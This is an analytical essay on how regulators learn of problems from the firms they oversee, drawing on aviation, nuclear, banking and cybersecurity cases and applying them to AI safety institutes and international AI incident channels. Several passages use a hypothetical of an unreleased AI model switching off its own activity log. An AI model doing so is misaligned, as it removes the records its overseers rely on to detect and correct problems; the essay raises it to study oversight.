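An official might go easy on a company out of friendship or complacency, or because he wants a job there. Much of the argument about the revolving door has relied on anecdotes, as Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* notes, but researchers have begun to trace officials' careers and compare them with their decisions.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors. It found three forms of capture, any of which an inspector could show without the others: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Past jobs did not predict identification or sympathy, but hoping for a future job in the industry did.

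A rule that bars former industry staff from becoming inspectors would therefore miss much of the problem and also keep out people who know how the industry works. A weakness of the study is that it measures attitudes. An inspector who sympathises with a struggling home may still report everything he finds there, and may hear more from its staff because of his sympathy.

Ambition can also make an official stricter. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested two hypotheses about trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on financial markets. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, a lawyer who wants a private job makes less effort, hoping to win favour with future employers. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, he works harder, because winning difficult cases develops his expertise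 and shows it to potential employers.

A study traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been more aggressive, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). They had tended to refer more cases to the Justice Department for possible criminal charges, or to name chief executives as defendants. The study's published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, concluded that the evidence overall supported the human-capital hypothesis but also reported some evidence of rent seeking.

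By contrast, Tabakovic and Wollmann found, in VoxEU's *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, that US patent examiners granted considerably more patents to the firms that later hired them. They consider capture the most likely explanation. Examiners might instead prefer to join firms whose applications are good, but the leniency lowered the quality of the patents the office granted.

These results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. The SEC study tested whether lawyers who left for private practice had been tougher overall, while the patent study tested whether examiners favoured their future employers. An official could easily do both, being tough on most of the industry to show how good he is at his job while going easy on the one company he hopes to join. Anyone who wants to detect favouritism therefore has to compare how an official treats his future employer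 with how he treats similar companies, rather than measure his average strictness.

The two job markets also differ. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC can sell a tough former prosecutor's expertise to its clients, while a firm that wants patents gains directly from a lenient examiner. AI developers have both kinds of reason to hire former officials. They need people who understand safety testing, but they may also welcome an official who doesn't ask for much.

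Later careers are hard to use as evidence because researchers know which job a person took but not which jobs he wanted. A lawyer who did favours for a firm and never got an offer would look like someone with no interest in leaving. Hayes (2015) also concentrated on measurement in a published discussion of the SEC study, examining how it measured revolving-door incentives and the strictness of oversight. Another critic told the New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that he did not disagree with the findings but doubted that a single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency.

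Besides leniency, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* mentions the concern that a former official may use inside knowledge to help his new employer. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) argues that the main risk at the SEC lies with the leaders of its divisions. Ordinary staff work closely together, and several levels of colleagues review their work, so it is hard for one of them to do a company a favour. The leaders, however, decide which problems the agency pursues.

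An informal call between an engineer and an official lacks both of the safeguards that seem to work at the SEC. No colleague reviews the call, so the official can do the company a favour by not writing anything down. He also has little chance to impress potential employers by pressing the engineer for test records, because nobody outside the call sees how well he does it, whereas naming a chief executive in a lawsuit makes a lawyer's reputation. So the incentive to be tough is probably weaker in private dealings than in the court cases that deHaan and colleagues studied, while the incentive to be lenient is at least as strong.

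### Problems that never enter the record

All of these studies depend on somebody having found and recorded a problem, or on a problem serious enough to cause a recall. Information that a company withheld and nobody discovered does not appear in the records, so a company that successfully hides everything can have the same records as one that hides nothing.

Even an honest inspection may catch an organisation on an untypical day. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) studied American nursing homes, where inspections are usually unannounced but follow a predictable schedule. Homes reduced their efforts just after an inspection and increased them as the next one approached, and patients' survival rose and fell with those efforts. The inspectors may have accurately described what they saw but still given too favourable a picture of the rest of the year. Long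 acquaintance could make this worse if it helps managers guess when an inspector will come.

Sending two inspectors separately can help estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's problems. If her 15 are also half of all the problems, the total is 30. The two lists contain 25 different problems, which leaves about 5 that neither inspector found.

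This calculation assumes that a problem one inspector missed was no harder for the other to find. That is false if the company has hidden the problem, because neither inspector will find it and the estimate will leave it out. For the same reason, the close agreement between independent inspectors in Australia shows that they judged what they saw consistently, but not that they saw everything.

Inspectors also know things that they don't write down. The American inspectors who thought a nursing home should probably close told the researchers accompanying them, but their enforcement action didn't show how strongly they felt. If a plant manager told a returning FDA investigator about a fault and the investigator agreed to leave it out of his report, private sharing would increase, but the record wouldn't show it. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct such conversations after an accident, because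 accident investigators with the power to demand emails and question witnesses ask who knew about a problem and whom they told.

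## Case histories from aviation, nuclear power, banking and cybersecurity

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, but United had no way of sharing this with TWA or the rest of aviation, according to NASA's history of the case.

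Case histories like this one can show who told what to whom, what protected the people who spoke, what an authority could have forced them to reveal, and what the public eventually learned.

### Pilots who report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up an incident-reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began on April 15, 1976, run by NASA and funded by the FAA.

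Anyone who works in aviation can send a safety report to NASA, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that reports can describe hazardous situations as well as unsafe events. NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form bearing the reporter's name as proof of reporting. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix it. NASA puts the reports without names into a public database and also uses them for research and a newsletter.

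The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. It may still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them.

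The waiver is valuable only because the FAA can punish pilots. A pilot who has strayed from his assigned altitude can avoid a suspension by doing a few minutes of paperwork. In the reporting model, a developer volunteers bad news to keep an official's cooperation, which is a less definite benefit and may not be enough to motivate disclosure.

AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA expected its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to receive more than 100,000 reports in 2023, and took this as a sign of a healthy safety culture. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) puts the ASRS average for the first part of 2025 at about 11,000 reports a month, or roughly 130,000 a year. In a separate programme run by ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF was less sure than NASA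 how to interpret its figures. It suggested that flying might have become safer, but also that fewer people might be taking part.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects a lot of adverse information from people with whom it has little informal relationship. Most pilots will never meet the analyst who reads their report. They rely on a written promise and on NASA's reputation for keeping names secret. NASA also removes the names from reports, so sharing them further is fairly harmless to the reporter.

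This would be harder to copy in AI. Many altitude errors are alike, but a detailed account of an unreleased model switching off its own log might identify the developer to anyone who works in the field. ASRS also mainly protects individuals from penalties for their own mistakes. An engineer who reports her employer's problem has more to fear from the employer, and a regulator's waiver would not protect her from that.

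### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor set MCAS off repeatedly.

After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of a congressional committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's announcement, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report on Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*,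 the committee found that Boeing kept crucial facts about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

One of these facts came from a simulator session in 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA. The FAA could have demanded the record and refused to certify the aircraft without it, but it didn't know the record existed. This is the situation in Dye's model, where a manager can stay silent because investors don't know whether he has any news.

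The FAA might have learned of the simulator result from Boeing employees it had appointed to act on its behalf. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who know the aircraft far better than its officials do. But Boeing pays these employees and decides on their promotions. Several of them knew about the result and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about four in ten respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict of interest among the House report's five main factors. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest.

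Boeing did share some important information, but it didn't reach all the officials who needed it. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during flight tests in 2016. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Similarly, if the official who took the engineer's call about the switched-off log told no one else, his colleagues could approve the model a month later without knowing that the log had been switched off.

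The committee also found that Boeing had too much influence over the FAA's decisions. In one case, FAA managers overruled their own specialists, who thought that debris from a failed engine could cut the cables that control the MAX's rudder. This looks like capture, but it is less clear that close ties caused Boeing to withhold information about MCAS. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, and drawing attention to MCAS made that requirement more likely. In the reporting model, k was very large, so even a very good relationship would probably not have led Boeing to share the information. Close ties may have mattered more by lowering p, the chance that the FAA would find out for itself.

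### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. In response, companies that operated nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an extraordinary transformation of nuclear safety after the accident and considers this self-regulation surprisingly successful. His title refers to the risk that another accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. This risk gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' mistakes, unlike the managers in Nanchang, who had a reason to keep useful news from their competitors.

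INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other plants, whose own experience in control rooms helps them recognise one that is badly run. The teams watch people work, question them and report to the plant's management. *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a study by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, noted that INPO's standards were broader than those of the industry's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and demanded more than the NRC's legal minimum. INPO also screens unusual events at nuclear plants and warns the rest of the industry about those that could happen elsewhere. A similar system in aviation might have warned TWA about United's near miss in time.

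INPO gives each plant a confidential rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing. The industry's own insurer also charges poorly rated plants more. These pressures resemble those on Coleman's diamond merchants.

Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's leaders, several of whom soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect after the NRC closed the plant. The NRC was also tightening its own supervision at the time, so it is difficult to say how much INPO contributed to the improvement in nuclear safety.

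INPO's inspection reports led to an unusually direct test of whether private sharing with a regulator can survive public disclosure. INPO gave copies to the NRC voluntarily, and the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to predict what would happen if the NRC released them. It found little evidence in the record beyond INPO's unequivocal statement that it would stop sharing the reports with the NRC.

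INPO stood to gain in court from making this threat, but the threat was credible because INPO had no duty to hand anything over. In 1992, an appeals court ruled that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provided voluntarily and would not normally publish. The campaigners objected that the NRC could have compelled INPO to hand over the reports, but the court would not make it do so. The NRC therefore kept receiving the reports without the public seeing them.

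INPO and the NRC still work closely together. In May 2026, the NRC published its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the two organisations prepared jointly for other countries to review. Such a joint report gives outsiders some information about American plants, but the regulator and the industry's own inspectors choose together what to include.

### Supervisors who needed the banks to talk

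The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. Some of its examiners spend years overseeing the same bank and have the legal power to demand that bank's records, but they failed to foresee the collapse of 2008. In 2009, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, to work with eight of the New York Fed's senior officers to determine what it should learn from this failure.

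Beim's group found that supervisors deferred too much to banks, and so looked for problems less aggressively and followed them up less forcefully. Staff were afraid to speak up, and the organisation valued consensus so highly that findings became milder as more people reviewed them. Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014) quotes Beim's warning that compromise often led to weaker demands on the banks. One supervisor told the group that he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark from the report, and he refused.

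In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) offered the Senate an explanation for why officials with such strong powers would be timid. Banks have to supply any data that a supervisor demands, but the data don't explain a bank's strategy or why it made a particular trade. To learn that, the supervisor has to talk to the people involved. Beim distinguished this kind of insight from information, and thought people would share it only in a collaborative relationship, so a confrontational supervisor would get only the facts.

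Beim had experienced this as a banker. In about 1980, he was selling swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, at a bank that the New York Fed supervised. Fed officials politely asked him to explain swaps, and he spent several hours doing so. He was candid, but they left with only an elementary understanding compared with that of the bankers who worked on swaps all day.

In Beim's account, the official also suffers when cooperation ends, because he can't do his job well without the bank's explanations. The reporting model omits this, since only the developer suffers in it. The bank can therefore use its cooperation to influence the official, who may become more lenient to keep getting explanations, without ever deciding to. Officials who oversee AI depend at least as much on explanations, because a log of a model's actions can be as hard to interpret as a list of trades.

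Beim said he had found no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests above the public's. He called what he had found the "weak form" of capture, in which the rules go against an industry's interests but the regulator does not enforce them strictly. He also believed that most of the able mid-career supervisors hoped for a job at a bank. That is a guess about their motives, and the study of SEC lawyers who later defended clients suggests that ambition can also make officials tougher.

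In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) said the New York Fed had moved some of its most senior people into front-line jobs at the largest banks, so that a bank's leaders would face someone confident enough to challenge them. Examination teams had to spend more time at the New York Fed's headquarters and less at the bank. Managers assessed examiners on their willingness to share their views. Examiners moved to another bank after three to five years, which Dudley thought was long enough to understand a bank without losing independence. The most important decisions went to a committee from across the Federal Reserve System, on which New York had 3 of the 16 seats. Supervisors also compared banks with each other more often.

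These changes are meant to preserve the relationship but make it depend less on one person. They resemble the practice of alternating inspectors at medical-device plants, because colleagues who don't know the bank can question an examiner's conclusions. Beim still thought moving more authority to Washington was a mistake. He wanted junior officers to have more responsibility, and regulators to wait three years before they could work in the industry.

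There are reasons to doubt that the reforms had worked by 2014. Carmen Segarra, one of the examiners the New York Fed hired after Beim's report, secretly recorded her colleagues before it dismissed her. By Beim's account of the recordings, the official in charge of supervising Goldman Sachs says he will press the bank hard, then behaves very timidly when he meets its staff. The same official had called one of the bank's deals "legal but shady". Dudley replied, in the Senate Banking Committee's hearing record *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015), that his lawyers had judged the deal legal, the Spanish authorities had not objected, and his staff had made Goldman correct any impression that they had approved it. This is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't address whether supervisors asked Goldman hard enough questions.

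A senator also asked Dudley why a Senate investigation, and not his own supervisors, had uncovered a scheme to hide Americans' money in secret accounts at Credit Suisse. Dudley answered that his supervisors concentrated on the soundness of banks and had never put much effort into detecting tax evasion. Officials in regular contact with a bank mostly learn about the subjects they already ask about. Fortune (2016) reported a related criticism from Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of another banking regulator. He thought that supervisors who work inside a bank get used to reviewing whatever its management presents, and he suggested rotating them between banks.

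Very little of this reached the public through official channels. Beim's report was confidential until a commission investigating the financial crisis subpoenaed it and posted it online. Journalists broadcast Segarra's recordings. The chairman of the 2014 hearing mentioned that confidential information had also leaked to Goldman Sachs, where a former New York Fed examiner received it from an old colleague.

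Supervision has since become lighter again. Smith and Cowley (2025) reported in the New York Times that the Federal Reserve instructed examiners across the country, in an October 2025 memo, to scrutinise banks much less closely. A day later, its head of supervision announced a 30 percent cut in her division's staff.

### Companies that share warnings about hackers

Since the late 1990s, American banks, electricity companies and firms in other industries have run information sharing and analysis centres. When a member detects an attack, its security staff can send the centre technical details, such as the internet address the attack came from. The centre passes these details to the other members, usually without naming the victim, so they can block the same attacker.

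Members tend to receive more information than they share, because the benefits of sharing go mostly to others. Suppose that reporting an attack costs a bank 5 in staff time and legal risk, and saves each of 50 other members 1. The industry gains 45, but the bank loses 5, and it will get the others' warnings whether or not it contributes. Over time, members could correct this by noticing who stays silent and no longer helping them. A dozen security chiefs who know each other well could do this, but it is much harder in a centre with thousands of members. The frankest exchanges therefore probably take place in small private groups, which leave out the companies that most need help.

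Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to make sharing less risky for companies. The act gives them privacy and liability protections when they share data about threats and vulnerabilities with the government and each other, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A company that follows the act's procedures is protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself, and the information it gives the government is exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

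Official audits suggest that legal protection was not enough to keep information flowing. The Department of Homeland Security set up a programme under the act to exchange warnings automatically. In 2020, the department's inspector general reported that more organisations had joined but that the quality of the information had improved little, partly because few participants contributed any. A later audit found that the number of warnings shared through the programme fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, after an important federal agency stopped contributing. The act's protections were in force throughout this period. They may still have been necessary, as business groups insist.

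The act was due to expire in September 2025. Congress has kept renewing it for short periods, but it has lapsed twice, once during a government shutdown that autumn and again early in 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that, as of early November 2026, the act was in force until December 11 and the House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035. The Senate had not yet debated its own version of the bill. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on free speech.

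Business groups warned before the latest renewal that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software vulnerabilities. Researchers could check such warnings against the sharing centres' records from the two earlier lapses. If the protections matter as much as companies claim, sharing should have dropped within days of each lapse and recovered afterwards.

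The government will soon be able to compel some of this information. A rule expected to take effect in early 2027 (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026) will require most larger companies in 16 sectors to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The rule covers attacks that have done serious harm, so a company that blocks an attack before it does damage will still decide whether to warn others, even though its warning could be the most useful.

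### Comparing the cases

| | Who told whom | What protected the teller | What an authority could compel | What reached outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots' reports | Aviation workers told NASA | Removal of names, and a waiver of penalties | The FAA could investigate and punish; NASA could compel nothing | Reports without names, in a public database |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing told some FAA staff some things | Little protected delegated staff from their employer | Any test record, if the FAA knew to ask | Little until two crashes and a congressional investigation |
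| Nuclear plants | Plants told visiting peers, and INPO told the industry and the NRC | Confidential ratings and reports | The NRC could inspect plants and shut them down | General accounts, but not the inspection reports |
| New York banks | Bank staff told their examiners | Confidential supervision | Any record, but not a frank explanation | Little until a subpoena and secret recordings |
| Cybersecurity | Companies told sharing centres and the government | Protection from lawsuits and public release | Little until the 72-hour rule takes effect | Technical warnings, mostly for members |

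The closest personal relationships did not produce the best information. Pilots told NASA about their own mistakes without knowing anyone there, while bank supervisors who dealt with the same bankers for years hesitated to press them. But the pilots also had much less to lose. Admitting a cockpit error does an airline almost no harm, whereas the truth about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, threatened sales of the aircraft. The difference in what they stood to lose may explain more than the difference in closeness.

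Both of the more successful arrangements depended on a regulator's legal power. Pilots wanted a waiver because the FAA could suspend them, and INPO's criticism mattered more because the NRC could close a plant. But the FAA and the New York Fed also had ample powers over Boeing and the banks, so power alone is not enough. Legal power worked best where someone other than the regulator collected the candid accounts. NASA could promise not to punish anyone, and INPO's inspectors could recognise problems without relying on the plant's managers to explain them. This suggests that AISI's lack of powers could help it hear from developers, if a regulator with powers exists and developers trust AISI not to pass on everything it hears.

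All five cases are well known, and that makes them a poor sample. People study ASRS because it succeeded and the 737 MAX because 346 people died. If a Boeing engineer once phoned a friend at the FAA about a flaw and Boeing then fixed it, there would have been no hearing about the call. Famous failures can also make ordinary features look like causes. Suppose officials are close to the manufacturer in nine out of ten certification programmes, and this has no effect on safety. Investigators would still find close ties in about nine out of ten crashes, and might well blame those ties. A better test would cover every aircraft type the FAA certified over several decades, including the many that never crashed, and check whether manufacturers with closer ties to officials disclosed more or fewer hazards before the aircraft entered service.

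## Contact between officials of different governments

Almost all of those cases took place within one country. But an American official who hears that a model has switched off its own logging might also want to warn colleagues in London or Tokyo, because people there will probably use the model too. The US government wants American companies to stay ahead, and no higher authority can order two governments to share what they know. Personal relationships might therefore matter more between countries than within them, although they also face more obstacles.

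### Colleagues in other governments

Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, objected to the assumption that states act as units. Departments of different governments often deal with each other directly, and cabinets and chief executives don't closely guide all of these dealings. Keohane and Nye thought that extensive personal contacts among officials and conflicts of interest between departments of the same government made such dealings easier. They argued that officials who keep meeting can develop a sense of collegiality, especially if they share a profession, and may come to see themselves as members of that group as well as representatives of their country.

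Anne-Marie Slaughter extended this idea in *A New World Order* (2004), which describes networks through which bank supervisors, competition authorities and other regulators exchange information, help each other enforce the law and gradually bring their rules closer together. Much like Coleman's diamond merchants, regulators in such a network have professional reputations to protect, so they have a reason to keep their promises even though nobody can force them to.

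Slaughter also recognised that such networks can be hard to hold to account. Two regulators may tell each other things that neither tells its own legislature, so they can share more privately across borders without disclosing more to anyone else.

### Ambassadors and specialists in Brussels

The Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers meet, is a good place to look for such loyalties because the same national officials negotiate there constantly. Its most important standing committee is Coreper, in which the member states' ambassadors to the EU (the permanent representatives) prepare the ministers' decisions. *Existing research on Council decision-making* quotes Simon Hix, who called it "the real engine for much of the work of the Council".

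Jeffrey Lewis interviewed many of these ambassadors and their deputies, and reported the results in *The Janus Face of Brussels* (2005) and other papers. He found that they still represented their countries but also felt responsible for getting agreements through the committee. They explained their domestic difficulties to each other, gave way on matters that another country cared about more, and sometimes persuaded their own governments to change their instructions. Lewis thought meeting in private helped, because they could make concessions without an audience at home.

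His evidence comes largely from what the ambassadors told him, and diplomats might well prefer to describe their work as problem-solving rather than haggling. Research on the Council's working groups, where more junior specialists examine proposals in detail, is less encouraging. Naurin (2010), in *Most Common When Least Important*, surveyed national representatives about how often they argued (discussed a proposal on its merits) and how often they bargained. Arguing was common, but its frequency varied a lot. The most powerful participants did the most of it, and it was most frequent in areas that governments had largely kept under their own control. As the title implies, officials seem to reason with each other less often on the matters where it would be more important.

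Kaniok (2016) observed working groups rather than asking their members about them. He saw officials bargaining for their countries' interests and concluded that the socialisation found in Coreper did not occur there. However, he analysed only what people formally said in meetings, and they may have spoken more frankly in informal conversation.

One possible explanation is that ambassadors deal with nearly every subject. An ambassador who gives way on fishing this week can ask for help on taxation next week, whereas a specialist in fishing has less to offer in return. Wilson and Vespa's participants also failed to stay honest when they couldn't agree how to divide the gains. Staff at AI institutes are more like the specialists, so regular meetings may not be enough to make them share information their governments would rather withhold.

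### Bank supervisors and the collapse of Icesave

Holthausen and Rønde's *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* (2004) models two supervisors who oversee the same multinational bank and each want what is best for their own country. One decides whether to close the bank, partly on the basis of what the other reports. The report is cheap talk, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The paper shows that the supervisors can't reach the best decision in every case unless their countries' interests are perfectly aligned, and that the outcome improves as those interests converge. The bank can also avoid closure by choosing which country to invest in.

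In a simplified example of what can go wrong, a bank has a branch abroad, and only its home supervisor knows the probability that the bank will fail, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The foreign supervisor can close the branch now, which costs the home country 2 and the foreign country 1. If the branch stays open and the bank fails, the home country loses 4 and the foreign country 10. The home supervisor therefore wants the branch closed only if the probability of failure is above 0.5, but the foreign supervisor wants it closed if the probability is above 0.1.

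If the foreign supervisor believed the statement "the bank is sound", the home supervisor would make it whenever the probability was below 0.5. The probability would then average 0.25, so leaving the branch open would cost the foreign country 2.5 on average, while closing it costs only 1. The foreign supervisor therefore closes the branch whatever it hears, and a home supervisor whose bank is sound cannot convince it. If closure cost the foreign country 3 instead, the foreign supervisor would leave the branch open when told the bank was sound.

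Something similar happened between Iceland and Britain in 2008. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki had collected savings from about 300,000 people in Britain through Icesave, which was a branch, so Iceland's supervisor was responsible for checking that the bank was solvent. British supervisors had spent months trying to get Landsbanki to move the savings into a British subsidiary, which they would have overseen. In mid-August, the Icelandic supervisor announced that the country's banks had passed its stress tests. Landsbanki collapsed on October 7.

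That day, the British finance minister, Alistair Darling, phoned his Icelandic counterpart, Árni Mathiesen. Darling asked whether British savers would get the minimum compensation that Iceland's deposit insurance fund owed them. According to the transcript, which the Icelandic media later published, Mathiesen said he hoped so but could not guarantee it. The next morning, Darling told BBC radio that Iceland did not intend to honour its obligations. Britain then froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law.

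The stress tests alone don't show whether the Icelandic supervisor was hiding anything. It was very small compared with the banks it oversaw, and it may have believed its own results. British officials, like the investors in Dye's model, couldn't tell whether the other side was withholding bad news or had no information. By October, a frank "I don't know" from Mathiesen did about as much damage as a refusal to answer would have done.

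Euro-area countries later dealt with this problem mainly by putting the European Central Bank in charge of supervising their largest banks. It has done so directly since November 2014, using teams that combine its own staff with national supervisors. Officials from different countries still have to get on with each other, but they now answer to a common authority, which American and British officials who oversee AI do not have.

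### The network of AI institutes

In November 2024, government AI institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, notes that the members committed to share research findings, the results of domestic evaluations, technical tools and ways of interpreting tests, all "as appropriate". This wording lets each member decide what to share.

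The members have also tested models together. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had released publicly. Later exercises tested models in ten languages, and then tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Running the same test in several countries shows how much the results depend on details of the set-up and helps each institute judge how far to trust the others' figures. But because Llama's weights were public, the first exercise didn't require any institute to reveal what a developer had told it in confidence.

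The government of the network's most important member changed in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left the following month. Reuters reported that none of the institute's staff would join the US delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names during 2025. The network did the same in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

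The network thus survived Kelly's departure, as did written and published work such as joint test reports and Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models. Outsiders can't tell whether the friendships survived too, because if an American tester still calls a former counterpart in London about a strange result, neither has much reason to disclose it.

Friendships between officials of different governments have limits, since the US government has asked developers to hold models back from AISI. Keohane and Nye described dealings that cabinets and chief executives do not closely guide. That was a fair description of AI testing in 2024, but presidents now discuss AI at summits, so officials probably have less freedom to decide what to tell a colleague abroad.

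### What the institutes should tell each other

The British and American institutes have better access to developers than the network's other members do, because the leading companies operate in their countries. Thurnherr proposes that before sharing information with the whole network, the two institutes ask whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or endanger national security. They would share the information if both answers are no, withhold it for now if either is yes, and otherwise decide case by case.

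| Thurnherr's recommendation | Kinds of information |
| --- | --- |
| Share with the whole network | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results; detailed testing methods; forecasts of risks and capabilities; test results for models already on the market |
| Withhold from the network for now | Test results for unreleased models; access to those models; model weights and other company secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

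In Thurnherr's view, sharing can save institutes from duplicating work, spare developers from conflicting demands, and give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. She also mentions less obvious drawbacks, such as the risk that if every institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same problem.

Most adverse information falls in the last row of the table. Suppose AISI's testers, rather than the engineer, had found that an unreleased model switched off its log. Under this scheme, they would withhold the result from the network until the model's release and then decide whether to share it. By then, people in every member country might be using the model. AISI could tell its partners to try a particular test without saying why, although an alert colleague would probably guess the reason.

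Thurnherr is cautious mainly because developers might stop confiding in an institute that passes on too much. She thinks this would be especially harmful if the institute cannot compel disclosure or doesn't know what to ask for. As with tripartism, a wider audience makes reporting riskier for the developer. An institute's good relationship with a developer can therefore make the institute a less useful partner for other governments. Thurnherr adds that the balance would change if institutes gained the power to compel developers to share information.

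She allows that the institutes could share some of the withheld material with individual trusted allies. This resembles Berardo and Scholz's hypothesis that people prefer small closed groups when a partner could do them serious harm. With such selective sharing, countries without close allies among the leading AI powers would be the last to hear about a dangerous model.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

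In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents, although they have much stronger reasons to keep things from each other than Britain and Iceland had.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials during trade talks in Manhattan on September 20, and kept restrictions on chip exports out of the discussion. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the AI talks as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, so the two teams already had a place to meet and some experience of each other. On October 8, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the next AI meeting would be, and its spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a report on the Chinese news site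 Wallstreetcn.

The two governments' accounts mostly agree, although the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI).

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks in New York, September | Bessent proposed incident alerts | The two sides held their first dialogue on AI |
| Summit in Washington, September | A dialogue on SI, to continue by November, and a channel for SI incidents | A dialogue on AI, to continue in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
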